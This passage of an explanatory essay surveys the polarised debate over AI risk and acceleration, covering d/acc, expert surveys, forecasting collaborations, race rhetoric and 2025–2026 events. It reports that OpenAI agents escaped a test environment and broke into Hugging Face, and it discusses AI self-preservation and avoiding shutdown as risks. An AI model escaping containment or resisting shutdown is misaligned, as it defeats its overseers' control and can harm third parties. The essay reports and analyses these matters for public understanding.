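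Cleaner indoor air is an example. Suppose a new virus spreads through the air in buildings, and each infected person passes it to three others on average. If better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps prevented 70% of those infections, each person would infect 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who had used AI to design it. Nobody would need to identify the terrorist in advance, and air filters would not help him carry out an attack.

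Few technologies are useful only for defence or only for attack. An AI that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair them and attackers exploit them, and the result depends on who uses it first and how quickly people install the repairs. d/acc also requires somebody to decide which technologies are dangerous and persuade rivals to slow their development. A company can endorse d/acc in full and exempt its own product by describing it as defensive.

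Superintelligence is the hardest case for d/acc, as it is for Sandberg's layers of protection. In January 2025 Buterin suggested two further measures. Governments could make the people who build, deploy and use AI legally liable for the harm it causes. If that seemed insufficient, they could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, for instance by making large AI chips stop working without regular authorisation from international bodies. Such a cut would give people more time to build defences, but it would need some of the central control that d/acc was meant to avoid.

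Selective acceleration also fits poorly with the TESCREAL thesis. Truthdig lists Buterin as a TESCREAList, and Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan suggests that Torres may really object only to technologies with an outsized risk of harm, a view that Bostrom developed first.

### More than two sides

People who want to restrain AI companies also quarrel with one another. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures but angered researchers who thought it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the two sides of this quarrel Ethics and Alignment, and warn that both are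 stereotypes.

Ethics researchers and Alignment researchers have a good deal in common. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same proposals for regulation. Both also worry about competitive pressure and about design faults that will be hard to undo later. Their deepest disagreement is probably over whether anyone will soon build an AI that people cannot control. Their priorities differ too, since Ethics researchers care most about people who are already disadvantaged, while Alignment researchers try to protect the greatest number, including future generations.

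Bristow and colleagues also list nine basic questions on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. If each question had only two answers, there would be 512 possible combinations, and two camps would account for two of them. Bristow and colleagues recognise that the answers may be strongly correlated, in which case few people would hold the other 510. Only a survey could show how strongly the answers are correlated, and they did not carry one out. Their evidence consists mostly of published arguments, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every example of hostility.

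They make five suggestions for cooperation:

- Governments and other institutions can give separate teams responsibility for separate risks, so that nobody has to agree on which matters most.
- Researchers from both groups can work on joint projects, such as legal protection for people who test AI systems independently.
- They can settle disputed facts by experiment where possible, for example by measuring whether current AI makes bioterrorism easier.
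- People can say publicly when they agree with the other side. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators", because their support is harder to dismiss.
- Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies can give the public a say in decisions that would otherwise belong to one community.

The first suggestion is the most practical, because governments already employ different people to prevent floods and burglaries. It would not resolve a dispute over a complete halt to superintelligence, because someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is almost impossible has little reason to accept a halt. Reconciling Ethics and Alignment would not bring in the accelerationists either. The paper gives strong reasons to distinguish among critics of the AI industry, but less information about how far those critics are from e/acc.

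Other guides to the debate count the sides differently, and there is no correct number. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) lists people worried about far-future dangers, people alarmed by present ones, and people concerned with business and national security. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, also counts three groups, but one of them is people worried mainly about AI and power, including Gebru and the political writer Michael Lind. A vote on a bill always produces two sides, however many reasons people have for their votes. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

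### Why the other positions get less attention

Some of these positions have had plenty of publicity. Torres noted in 2023 that the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had used or investigated the term TESCREAL, and Andreessen for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Bristow and colleagues argue that newspapers and social media still exaggerate the conflict between two sides, but they do not count articles or airtime.

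They argue that extinction is prominent in the debate because people gain from talking about it. Frightening stories attract readers, and people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. AI companies benefit too, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. Talk of extinction may also get executives invited to advise regulators, and distract those regulators from copyright, privacy and pay. A forecast that hospitals will adopt AI gradually is far less useful for writing headlines or raising money.

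This is plausible, but it explains the attention to extinction better than the attention to accelerationists. An incentive to tell a story also does not show that anyone told it for that reason. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, says publicly that the fear of extinction is misplaced, so at least some commercial interests favour the opposite message.

Gebru puts more weight on funding. In Truthdig's conversation she recalled that a decade earlier, people who worried about superintelligence were on the fringe of AI research and other researchers could avoid them. She said that effective altruists had since put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, and that people with these ideas were now at the forefront of funding in the field. Some of the money also reaches journalism. Justen, who wrote the guide to the tribes as a talk for journalists new to AI, works for the Tarbell Center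 for AI Journalism and discloses that it receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major player in the debate. The disclosure does not show that the funder influenced what anyone wrote.

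## Whether the camps disagree about facts or values

Yudkowsky told the Humanity+ panel that he and the other speakers disagreed about predictions, not values, and he was probably right about that panel. The wider dispute involves at least five questions.

| Question | Answers people give | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will superintelligence come? | Within years, within decades, never | Yes, but perhaps only when it arrives |
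| Can people control it? | Yes, like other tools; not yet; never | Partly, through tests on weaker systems |
| Can anyone stop it? | No, because rivals would carry on; yes, by treaty | Partly, but what people believe affects the answer |
| Would it be a loss if machines or posthumans replaced us? | Yes; not if they were better than us | No |
| Who may decide? | Companies and their customers, governments, everyone affected | No |

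People often blur questions of fact and value by asking whether someone is for or against AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, separates approval of AI from beliefs about how well it works and how fast it will advance. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect powerful AI soon, but only Andreessen welcomes it. A person may disapprove of AI because they expect it to go wrong, or because they dislike what would happen if it went right.

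### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in long interviews with scientists, founders and authors on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted each guest's premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met, and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

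Of 9,182 such pairs, 7,526 reached incompatible conclusions. Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled all their others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

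Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts were about a tenth of what the guests said and a quarter of what they disagreed about.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would take the most complex software ever written, running for a century or more without a bug. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure.

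This is good evidence about the podcast's guests, but the topic excludes much of the conflict over values, because almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad. Leon Kass feared a future in which everybody is alive and content, and a debate about extinction doesn't address that fear.

Values mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, accounting for about a third of the disagreement. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that it could, but he thought contact with real people was better. Guests drew only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions about companions, and the excess of disputes about values was not statistically significant.

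### Tools, agents and attempts at persuasion

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 experts completed at least part of it. Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and to want AGI soon. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and prioritised safety research. Asked to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

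The clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also held views from both clusters. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

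Field asked one question that was plainly about values, namely whether some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about. 57% of respondents agreed, and answers to it had little connection with respondents' other beliefs. In this small sample, concern for AI welfare did not go with wanting to build AI quickly.

Field suspects that many unconcerned experts don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. But the correlation between knowing the term and taking the risk seriously was weak, and it could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent a randomly chosen short text, such as an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Wired* essay or a news story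 that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a far longer test, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

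The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their failure to converge. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those attributed the change to new political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The failure to converge is more interesting than the estimates, which are now a record of what 22 people thought in 2023.

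Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics did not trust long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years went by without one. On average, though, the answer would close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

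Much of the gap concerned timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when humans reached their continents. These are beliefs about facts, but events by 2030 are unlikely to refute either.

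### Arguments from the history of technology

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the argument is really about history. They ask why some people expect AI to transform society while others do not, leaving aside whether it will be good or bad. In their view, the answer depends on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

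Their best example is a long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Early on, nobody can tell the two curves apart. The S-curve's proportional growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the rate of the matching exponential, x is the present level and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and it slows to half the exponential rate only at half the ceiling.

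Both methods have failed badly. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun with figures for coal extraction, predicted that progress would become almost "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini are right that a fitted curve proves very little about the distant future, but they go too far in claiming that science cannot answer any of the three questions. Anyone can measure the pace of innovation as it happens. And if a machine did research better than any scientist, most governments would not care whether philosophers called it intelligent.

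### What 2025 and 2026 have changed

On timing, events have favoured people who expected fast progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter of the experts gave 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, Live Science reported.

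Superforecasters have revised their AI timelines more than experts have. By spring 2026 their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel gave these dates before the Navier–Stokes result. But people who agree about dates may still disagree about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, accurate short-term forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than poor ones.

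The sharpest remaining dispute about speed is between Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes machines that automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of this self-improvement 2 to 10 years away. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply.

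Conversely, it would count against Kokotajlo's group if AI took over most research at the leading companies and progress hardly accelerated. The evidence is mixed. The group later estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario, but also that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount, which the blog Second Thoughts considered the more important number. Both groups agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the Navier–Stokes proof has probably refuted that already, if mathematics counts as science.

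Neither side has had the evidence it asked for on control. The sceptics of 2023 wanted to see dangerous behaviour, and the worried participants looked mainly for progress in alignment. Opinion has still shifted a little towards the worried side. In the joint essay, even Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often miss AI systems with the wrong goals. They think other safeguards can manage the danger, but Kokotajlo's group expects those safeguards to fail against superhuman systems.

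How fast AI progresses also affects how dangerous people think it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progressed rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progressed slowly. Some panellists thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. They may well be right, but Anthropic's ability to withhold the model means it was still under the company's control.

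Whether anyone can stop AI is harder to test. Accelerationists would have to reconsider if a major power halted its programme and its rivals held back too, as would supporters of a ban if countries signed one and then secretly broke it. Neither has happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which shows that a government can act quickly against a finished product. The directive did not stop anybody from training a better one, and Lawfare reports that the models were available again on 1 July.

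Whether AI can be stopped also depends partly on whether people believe it can be. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. Beliefs affect the prospects for a treaty in the same way, since few governments will sign one if they expect the others to cheat.

### Replacement and the right to decide

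No experiment could show whether the end of humanity would be a loss if better minds took its place. Evidence could still matter to some successionists. If scientists found that machines feel nothing, a person who wanted the universe full of happy minds would have to give up on machine successors. The finding would make no difference to someone who thinks humans matter in their own right, or to someone who cares only about intelligence and energy.

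Who has the right to decide is also a question of values, although people often argue about it with factual claims. Gebru and others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm and gives technology executives too much influence over policy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument formally and found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. Even if executives had no special influence, people would still disagree about whether a company may risk the lives of those who never agreed to it.

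### The same risk and opposite policies

Two people can agree on every forecast and still want opposite laws. Suppose Anna and Ben must choose between building superintelligence now and banning it forever. Both think that if it is built, there is a 20% chance that it would kill everyone and leave nothing of value, a 50% chance that posthumans or machines with rich mental lives would gradually replace humans, and a 30% chance that humans would stay much as they are and use AI as a tool. They each score how good the three outcomes would be, and their scores differ for only one outcome.

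| Outcome | Chance | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Posthumans or machines replace humans | 50% | 300 | 20 |
| Humans remain and use AI as a tool | 30% | 150 | 150 |
| **Average if they build it** | | **195** | **55** |
| **Permanent ban** | | **100** | **100** |

Anna wants to build superintelligence and Ben wants to ban it. Anyone who shared their forecasts and scored the posthuman future above 110 would side with Anna.

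Better safety research would not change Ben's mind. If engineers removed the risk of extinction and the other two outcomes kept the same proportions, his average would rise only to 69. Anna would prefer the ban if the risk of extinction rose above 59%. They might also agree on a pause, because both would score a delayed launch above an immediate one if waiting cut the risk to 5%. That comparison leaves out the people who would die during the wait, whom Bostrom designed his threshold formula to count.

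A survey might make Anna and Ben appear to disagree about the facts. Asked for the probability of doom, Anna would say 20%, but Ben might say 70% because he counts replacement as doom too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports published estimates from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, but it is unclear from the numbers alone how much of that range comes from different definitions of doom.

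People who know the same things can also give different probabilities because they treat what they don't know differently. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. One person might put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, counting only the side they are sure of, while another might put it at four in six, counting every side that could have one.

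The reverse of Anna and Ben's case also occurs. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high".

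## How talk of acceleration shapes the split

The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration had eight weeks to find out where they agreed. But most people follow the argument over AI through speeches, posts and headlines, where speakers often make it seem that only two policies are possible. Accelerationists do this in several ways, and people who warn of catastrophe can do it too.

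### How the middle options disappear

Many accelerationists call superintelligence inevitable. If it will arrive whatever anyone does, there is no point in debating whether to build it, only how fast. Founders and governments both talk this way. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach thought such talk could be self-fulfilling, because governments that invest on the strength of a promise come under pressure to deliver it.

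Inevitability is not a reason to hurry, though. People who know winter is coming use the time before it to insulate their houses. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was asking companies to slow down.

The race with China gives people a reason to hurry. Suppose a government thinks that a superintelligence built by its own companies has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a careless rival has a 30% chance. If only the first superintelligence matters, holding back raises the risk to 30% when the rival is certain to go ahead, but lowers it to 15% when the rival has a 50% chance of going ahead. The government should race if it puts that chance above two in three. It can therefore switch from restraint to racing while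 fearing superintelligence as much as before. These calculations leave out a joint slowdown, which might reduce the risk to 5%.

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued against regulation by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that such talk discourages regulation at home and reduces international agreements to toothless statements of principle.

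Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder closes off compromise in another way. People can weigh one harm against another and settle somewhere in the middle, but they won't compromise over what they consider murder. Someone can accept that delay does harm and still favour slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he works on AI by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, yet he asks for slower progress.

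Hostile names make it harder to see that middle positions exist. "Doomer" is older internet slang for someone who expects civilisation to collapse. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", spread among e/acc supporters and sounds like "incel". Neither word distinguishes a person who wants safety tests from one who would bomb data centres. People who use these names often go on to question their opponents' motives. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Some of the funding is real, as Gebru has also complained, but someone who assumes that every warning is paid for will dismiss even a correct one.

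People who warn of extinction can rule out a middle position by much the same reasoning. If a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, building it carefully is hardly better than building it carelessly, and a company's precautions only make the project look respectable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) adds that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two.

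Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they do, his charge that they are gambling with people's lives is reasonable. But it can still make compromise harder, because it is as hard to bargain with someone who is gambling with your life as with a murderer.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. *The Atlantic* described the dismissal as the climax of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes, one eager to sell products quickly and the other afraid of extinction. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

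There was some evidence for this account. Two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and a third, Ilya Sutskever, was leading OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence. But Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days during the crisis, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only a summary, so it does not settle the question. Toner, who lost her board seat, also complained mainly about Altman's honesty, saying in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

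Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors need accurate information about a technology more if they think it could be dangerous. The employees also had a financial reason to support Altman, since a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion would have made many of them rich and was in doubt without him. Even so, the story of two schools has lasted. Nearly three years later, *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, still described the episode as an in-house coup led by safety-focused colleagues.

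### Winning the race

The US government made the language of an AI race official in 2025. In January, Trump issued an executive order calling on the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", and in July the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Oldenburg and Papyshev read the order as a sharp turn towards accelerationism, since it presents regulation mainly as an obstacle to American supremacy. Officials had worried about China before, but they now drew a different conclusion from that worry. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that Joe Biden had also stressed keeping AI away from adversaries.

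Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some advocates of the race story are sincere and others want government contracts or looser rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told the site that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article argues that the race story may misrepresent China's aims and has distorted the debate in both countries. Other critics agree; the notes to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cite an essay called "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race".

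Fisher and Severini's point about inevitability also applies to talk of a race. An official who announces a race for "global dominance" gives the other side a reason to speed up, even if both governments would have preferred to go slowly. This is a hypothesis about how officials reason, and the best evidence would be records of their private discussions.

American voters have accepted only part of the argument for an AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. But when asked to choose in an April 2026 survey, described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey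 finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups, which has an interest in the result. The two findings are compatible, because people can want their country to lead in AI and still object to removing safety rules.

### September 2026

The exchange of September 2026 began with an accident in July, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their confined environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

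In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to include authoritarian states. He argued that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead in the race with China.

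Other heads of large AI companies supported him, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This did not fit the view that the people building AI and the people worried about it were on opposite sides.

Trump replied on 14 September in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and said that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres. He wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His suggestion that regulation would bankrupt AI companies is hard to reconcile with an accusation that eNCA says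 accelerationists often make, that these companies want regulation in order to crush their rivals.

Basu observed that Trump was describing a long and complicated argument in the terms his party had used for older disputes, such as those over the Russia investigation and climate change. Critch and Krueger had feared this would happen, and had also drawn the comparison with climate change. But party language does not always match policy. In the same month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

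The next day AFP wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps" with a cautious middle. It placed Amodei among the doomers with Yudkowsky, and put OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle. Amodei describes his own position as a "middle way". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban. On what to do next, Amodei was far closer to Altman, who had just endorsed his proposal, than to Yudkowsky. AFP's list is a fair guide to who was arguing with whom, but a reader who relied on it would misjudge what several of them wanted. "Hardened" also implies a change over time, and AFP gave no earlier measurement for comparison.

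The dispute has occasionally involved threats and violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, *Wired* reported. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco house. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged a man who they said opposed AI. Groups campaigning for a pause condemned the attack. Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He may be right, but warnings about extinction cannot explain the attack on their own, because a great many people have read them and attacked no one.

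### What three manifestos have in common

Writers have long asserted that the way people talk about AI divides them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the AI race had come with stronger in-group and out-group thinking. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. These are informed opinions, and neither work measured how far apart people's views were before and after they heard such stories about AI.

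In 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the stories told in one text from each of three groups: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They asked the same questions of each text along four dimensions.

| | MIRI (2025) | Andreessen (2023) | DAIR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
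| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments act | Abundance, perhaps among the stars | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and everyone loses if it fails | Builders and markets bring progress, and regulators obstruct it | Communities share the decisions and get paid for their part |
| Role of science and technology | Could pass out of human hands | Can solve any material problem | A political matter, which people may refuse |
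| Who can change the course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs | Organised communities |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, in the sense that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This definition is too broad, because almost any serious warning would meet it, including a doctor telling a patient that he will die without an operation. The comparison is more useful for showing how the remedies differ. MIRI wants a global off switch, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants power to pass to communities. Each text contains little about compromise with the other two.

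One text cannot represent a whole group, and manifestos exist to rally supporters, so they probably make the groups look more rigid than they are. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, in which companies, charities and other organisations expressed several competing ideas of what AI is and what law can do about it. They also point to government policies that resemble the manifestos, such as Trump's 2025 order, but acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers. Both the order and Andreessen's manifesto might simply express what investors had wanted for years.

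### Experiments on headlines and messages

Experiments that assign stories to people at random can test how those stories affect them, which a reading of manifestos cannot. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

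Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. The participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to do so within ten years, and how serious the effect would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

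| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly failed the corrected test, and the larger Study 3 showed no such fall. In every condition of Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

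This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. As the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out, it doesn't show what happens in a ministry that can afford only one AI team. The evidence on that question is less direct. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that attention to immediate harms had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and had in some cases grown with it. But it might have grown more without competition from that talk.

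None of Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes measures polarisation. If the headlines frightened some readers and annoyed others, the average effects in the table would not reveal it. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask how readers felt about people on the other side, so the results cannot show whether the headlines made anyone despise accelerationists.

Experiments suggest that talk of an AI race sways the public less than its critics fear. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes a test of several messages about competition with China. Most did little to change people's preferences. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which produced a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. However, the test took place years before ChatGPT, and reading a short message once is very different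 from hearing a president repeat the same claim for two years.

Optimistic stories about a technology can weaken support for regulating it, even when they don't argue against regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. Those who read the positive version became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. The study was about energy and climate, not superintelligence.

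### Did the stories cause the split?

The quarrel is much older than current slogans such as "decel". Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about relinquishment in 2000, and de Garis had named his two camps ten years before that. The newer language could still have widened the split, but so could at least three other causes.

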